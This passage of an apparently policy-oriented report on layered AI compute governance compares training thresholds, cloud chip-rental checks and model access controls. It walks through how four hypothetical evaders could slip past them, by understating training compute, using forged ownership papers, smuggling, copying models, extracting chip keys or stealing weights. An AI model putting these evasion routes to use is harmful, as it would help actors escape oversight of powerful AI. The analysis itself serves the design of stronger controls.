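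New controls would also take years to have much effect, because most of them can't be added to chips already in use. Location checks may be an exception, since the H100 already has a protected area that could run them, but older chips such as the A100 would remain untracked. The distributed-training study found these older chips useful to an evader, and its simulated sites could combine them with newer ones. Huawei has no reason to adopt American controls on its own chips. None of these proposals would cover the ordinary laptops that can run a small open-weight model.

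## Do the layers cover one another's gaps in practice?

Most evaders face only one of the three layers, so the layers cover few of one another's gaps. Thresholds apply to developers, checks on chip rentals apply to companies that need a lot of chips, and access controls apply to people who query someone else's model. The calculation that three mediocre controls together let through less than 3% of evaders holds only if each evader has to get past all three.

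### Four evaders

| Evader | Layer that binds | Layers that don't | Route that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer avoiding its legal duties | Training-compute threshold | Cloud checks, which would leave out American customers, and access controls, which are its own | Understating its compute, or training an efficient model below the threshold |
| Chinese laboratory renting chips abroad | US rule on remote access | Access controls, which such laboratories have often bypassed, and thresholds, which mostly require reports | Unlinked data centers, licensed or smuggled chips, copying |
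| Small criminal group | Access controls | Thresholds and limits on chip rentals, both far above its needs | An open-weight model |
| State with its own data centers | None | All three | Training its own model, or stealing one |

Evidence of copying and smuggling supports the row on the Chinese laboratory. The other rows rest mainly on what the rules cover and on Ansari's ratings, which are one researcher's judgments rather than a record of events.

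Suppose an American developer trains a model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP but claims to have used 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would not have covered an American company. Access controls don't restrain the developer either, because the developer runs them. Ansari rated 20 inference controls against a dishonest developer at three levels of capability, and 45 of the 60 ratings are "not applicable".

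The European threshold partly covers this gap. Both the false figure and the true one exceed 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that offers the model in Europe still has to notify the European Commission. To escape both sets of duties, it would have to understate its compute by a factor of 18, which is much riskier because outsiders can often estimate a model's compute from its test scores to within a factor of two or three.

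The developer has little reason to lie about its training compute now. The states mostly require it to disclose its safety practices and report incidents, which is a small burden for a company that has just spent $250 million on a training run. It would have a much stronger motive under a licensing law that selected models by compute, because a false figure could let it avoid waiting for approval.

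A Chinese laboratory faces more controls than the other three evaders. Anthropic refuses it as a customer, and a foreign data center needs a license to get chips for Chinese customers who together use more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The laboratory could instead design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them, but the factory has to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data center chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule also gives designers in countries that need a license for AI chips fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

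But in January the same agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), had agreed to consider licenses case by case for shipping chips to China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with about the same TPP as the H100. An order of 5,000 H200s for use in China would total 79 million TPP, more than six times the amount at which renting in Malaysia requires a license. BIS could refuse the order, but a laboratory that can no longer rent chips abroad can at least apply to buy them.

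The laboratory is the only one of the four for whom one layer makes up for another's failure. If it gets past Anthropic's access controls and copies Claude, it still needs chips for reinforcement learning and to serve its users, so limits on renting chips reduce what it gains. But copying also reduces the compute the laboratory needs, which makes those limits less effective.

A criminal group that wants help writing attack programs will probably try a public chatbot first and face the provider's filters and account checks, which work reasonably well against unskilled users. Training-compute thresholds and cloud customer checks are irrelevant, because the group isn't training a model and needs very few chips. Sixteen H100s, enough to run many large open-weight models, cost about $23,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. At 40% utilization, they perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a month, less than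 a thousandth of the amount at which Egan and Heim would start checking customers.

Identity checks on small cloud customers might not stop the group either, since criminals who steal logins could probably use someone else's identity. Access controls therefore delay the group only until a good enough open-weight model appears, perhaps eight months later.

A state with its own data centers may not need to evade any rules. If it got its chips legally, it breaks no American law by training a model at home. Ansari found no inference control adequate against a state that runs a model itself, and concludes that hardware controls, export controls and international agreements have to cover that case. The three layers restrain a state only when it acts as a customer, for example by querying an American model through a front company. Otherwise, the state is limited mainly by how many chips it has and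 how well American developers guard their weights.

### Sharing information between layers

A layer that fails to stop an evader may still produce a record that another layer could use. Egan and Heim call the cloud company a "natural checkpoint" for rules based on a training-compute threshold, because it knows how many chip-hours each customer used. They also suggest using this information to check whether AI companies are keeping their voluntary commitments.

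A cloud bill would reveal a large understatement of training compute, but not always a small one. The developer that trained its model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP might have used the same amount on experiments, for a total of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and a bill of about $500 million. An honest developer whose final run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP could have the same bill if its experiments took three times as much, which is within the usual range.

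Records of particular clusters would reveal more. A 90-day run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 59,000 H100s, while a 90-day run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 29,000. A regulator that knew the dates of the final run could ask the cloud company how many chips were working together then.

Access logs could help regulators find the small, capable models that compute thresholds miss. If a company trains such a model by copying a larger one, the larger model's provider may be the first outsider to know, as Anthropic was with MiniMax. A warning from the provider would help the European Commission decide which models below its threshold to examine.

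The same logs could help cloud companies check their customers. If someone used one payment card to open hundreds of fraudulent Claude accounts, a cloud company would want to know before renting chips to the card's owner.

Some records already overlap. Customers can use Claude through Google's cloud service as well as directly from Anthropic. Ansari reports that when Google's customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, Google keeps their prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic can't switch this off, so Google could still have logs if Anthropic made a mistake with its own. But Google's logs cover only requests made through Google, and an attacker can choose a different platform.

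The law requires few of the most useful exchanges:

| Information | Who would receive it | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has crossed the EU threshold | European Commission | Yes |
| List of intended remote users of exported chips | BIS | Yes, for chips licensed under the January 2026 rule |
| Reports on chips for American companies in the five countries that need special licenses | BIS | Yes, if the company uses the exemption |
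| Cloud company's record of a developer's compute | Regulators that enforce thresholds | No |
| Evidence of copying from access logs | Other AI companies, cloud companies and governments | No |
| Customer lists that could reveal split jobs | Other cloud companies | No, and antitrust law may restrict it |

*Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes several conditions besides the list of remote users. Before each shipment, an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips have the technical capabilities stated in the license application. By contrast, compute thresholds don't require anyone outside the company to confirm the developer's compute figure.

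Morrison Foerster explains that the reports on the five countries come from whoever exports or transfers the chips, which is not necessarily the company that runs the data center. BIS could compare these reports with the lists of remote users and with license applications to find a laboratory that obtains computing power from many sources. This would work only where suppliers know who their customers are. A report to BIS also doesn't automatically reach the European Commission or the state attorneys general, who enforce the thresholds.

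Executive Order 14110 planned to make cloud companies report large training runs. A new law could revive that duty and extend it to domestic developers. Egan and Heim also want the US government to publish guidance on what antitrust law allows cloud companies to share, which may be the cheapest improvement available.

Companies would do better to share suspicions than approvals. If a cloud company discovers that a customer's documents were forged and tells Anthropic, Anthropic can reject the customer too. Accepting a customer because a cloud company has already approved it would let one forged document get past both companies' checks.

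### Shared weaknesses

Controls on chip sales, chip rentals and model access all depend on knowing who owns a company. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, after its retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about it. The November rule on remote access uses the same headquarters test, and Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A firm in Singapore that hides its parent in Shenzhen could therefore use the same false papers to buy chips, rent more of them and open a Claude account.

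The headquarters test might also miss companies that don't hide their ownership. For example, a company based in Singapore but owned by individuals in China has no Chinese parent company. BIS expects data centers to look for ownership or control by people in China, but the license requirement seems to depend on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that a safeguard isn't independent if it relies on the same source of identity as the system it is meant to check. A control based on behavior, like the pattern detection that exposed the fraudulent Claude accounts, is a better backup for an identity check.

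The federal controls can also fail together without anyone evading them, because they depend on one government. This kind of common-cause failure has happened twice. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the planned reports from both developers and cloud companies, and the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule dropped controls on both chips and model weights.

The remaining federal controls are all based on export law. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of a company's software on an American server as an export, provided that they can't download the software or receive any code or controlled technology. A court that took the same view could block another order like the one against Anthropic's models in June.

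A later administration could also withdraw the November rule. The European and state thresholds don't depend on export law, so they protect better against a change in federal policy than another BIS rule would. Congress could still override the state laws.

Many of the technical checks depend on Nvidia. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads counters built into Nvidia's chips, and proposals for attestation and location checks rely on secret keys inside the chips. Someone who extracted those keys could forge a chip's location and a report of what it had computed. Nvidia also loses money whenever a control prevents a sale. Google's own chips provide some diversity, but regulators would need separate tools to monitor them.

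The largest cloud companies have several roles. Google, for example, develops Gemini, rents out chips and sells access to Claude, so someone who opens a Google cloud account with false papers may get both chips and Claude by fooling one company. Ansari sees large cloud companies as a natural place to intervene because they can apply controls to both training and inference. That is convenient for a regulator, but a single careless compliance department or hacked login system can then weaken two layers.

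Ownership ties create a different problem, because a cloud company that has invested in a developer loses money if its report damages the developer's business. Amazon's apparent report in June about Anthropic's model doesn't show what Amazon would do about an unreported training run. A cloud company that competes with a customer might be too eager to report it.

### When can one control replace another?

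If two controls do the same job, a regulator may need only one of them. Ansari compares his 20 inference controls with another 20 that apply to chips, data centers and cloud companies, which he calls hardware-level controls. He sorts the inference controls into four groups:

| Relationship to hardware-level controls | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel: a similar control works at either stage | 9 | Counting the tokens a user consumes, or the chip-hours a cloud customer rents |
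| Layered: the inference control needs a hardware control beneath it | 3 | Keeping a model within one country, which requires proof of where the chips are |
| Divergent: the aim is the same but the methods differ | 1 | Proving mathematically that a model gave an answer, or that a training run took place |
| No counterpart | 7 | Filtering a model's answers |

Ansari's conditional substitution principle concerns the nine parallel controls. It holds that an inference control and its hardware-level counterpart provide comparable coverage under two conditions:

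1. Most of the activity that the regulator cares about happens at the stage where it applies the control.
2. People can replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse, only to a limited extent.

Suppose a regulator wants to know who is using a dangerous model. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, identity checks on the developer's users are enough, and checking everyone who rents chips would add little. But if the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on rented chips without dealing with the developer. The regulator would then need identity checks at cloud companies, and even those would miss people who own their hardware.

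The second condition fails if inference scaling lets a small model match a far larger one, because a limit on training doesn't cover the extra inference. A limit on inference can shift work back to training, for example by encouraging people to fine-tune the model instead. Ansari concludes that limiting either stage alone is then inadequate, and that the three layered controls become more important because they use evidence from the hardware, which runs both training and inference.

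Both conditions look doubtful in December 2026, because open-weight models are close to the frontier and extra inference can replace a lot of training. So a government that controls training can't safely assume it doesn't need to control inference, or vice versa.

The principle is a helpful way to spot redundant controls, but it rests on argument rather than experiment. Ansari doesn't specify how much substitution is too much. Some of the pairs are less alike than the word "parallel" suggests. For instance, he pairs suspending a model's service with switching off a chip, but suspending service wouldn't affect a state that has stolen the weights.

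Two records can both be worth keeping even when their coverage is similar. An AI company counts tokens and its cloud provider counts chip-hours, so a regulator with both records can compare figures from two businesses. If the AI company falsified its count, the regulator might detect it from the cloud provider's bill.

A more practical problem is that the hardware the layered controls need isn't ready. Location checks still need engineering work and wide adoption. Ansari estimates that certificates issued by secure hardware for individual answers need perhaps five to ten years of research.

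### Concentration of power

Every added control gives someone the power to refuse, and a few American companies and one government now hold most of that power. Sahoo and Shenk observe that the features that make compute governable, such as its concentration in a few places, also make control over it worth acquiring.

Some supporters of compute governance see this power as a benefit. Egan and Heim write that their scheme would give the United States more leverage to promote or enforce AI standards internationally. They cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, to limit the use of cutting-edge American chips to those who agree to minimum standards. A cloud company in Brazil would have to follow those standards without any say in them.

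Events in 2026 illustrate this worry. One letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. BIS's November rule took effect before the public could comment, and favors American cloud companies over local competitors in five countries.

Companies' decisions can be hard to challenge too. Ansari notes that a business using another developer's model through a cloud platform can't configure or appeal the platform's extra controls. He also considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. If he is right, the usual comparison with banks' customer checks understates how much access controls intrude on privacy.

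Most countries have little influence over training. Ansari cites research that distinguishes countries with the computing power to govern training from those whose influence is mostly limited to the use of finished models. Even authority over use is divided, since one query can come from a user in one country, go to a company based in a second, and run in a third on chips designed in a fourth.

Removing the controls wouldn't spread power evenly, because the same companies would still own most of the chips and the best models, and they would have fewer duties. Dividing the controls among bodies that don't answer to each other would make more sense. Abuse would be harder, since no single body could use all the layers against a rival or critic, and there would be fewer of the common-cause failures that come from relying on one government. However, decisions would be slower, and the bodies would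 need to share more information across borders.

Under the January chip rule, the laboratory that tests a shipment can't have a financial stake in the companies involved or be controlled by a company headquartered in China. A compute law could similarly have an independent auditor compare a developer's declared FLOP with its cloud bills. But the January rule also requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and do its testing there, which would do little to reassure someone who distrusts the American government.

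*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could stop any training run above an agreed amount of compute. The proposal draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It would combine limits built into chips, a registry that tracks chips and their users, and legal controls on production and exports. It also separates making the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. The paper compares this to taxation, in which a tax code defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages and auditors check the records afterwards.

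None of the present layers restrains a state with its own data centers, but such a system could if the state agreed to join. Ansari likewise thinks an international agreement is uniquely suited to monitoring inference spread across several countries, because its members could together see activity that no single government can.

But Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the proposal's three parts to the legs of a tripod and say that removing one could make the whole system collapse, whereas defense in depth is meant to keep working when one layer fails. They also acknowledge that the political will and the technology may not be in place.

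A global system wouldn't automatically answer the objection about power either, because whoever could stop every large training run in the world would have more power over AI than the US government has now. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe an arrangement in which countries check each other's compliance. That arrangement is more promising on this point because no central body needs the power to stop training runs, but it would still depend on rival governments agreeing to the checks.
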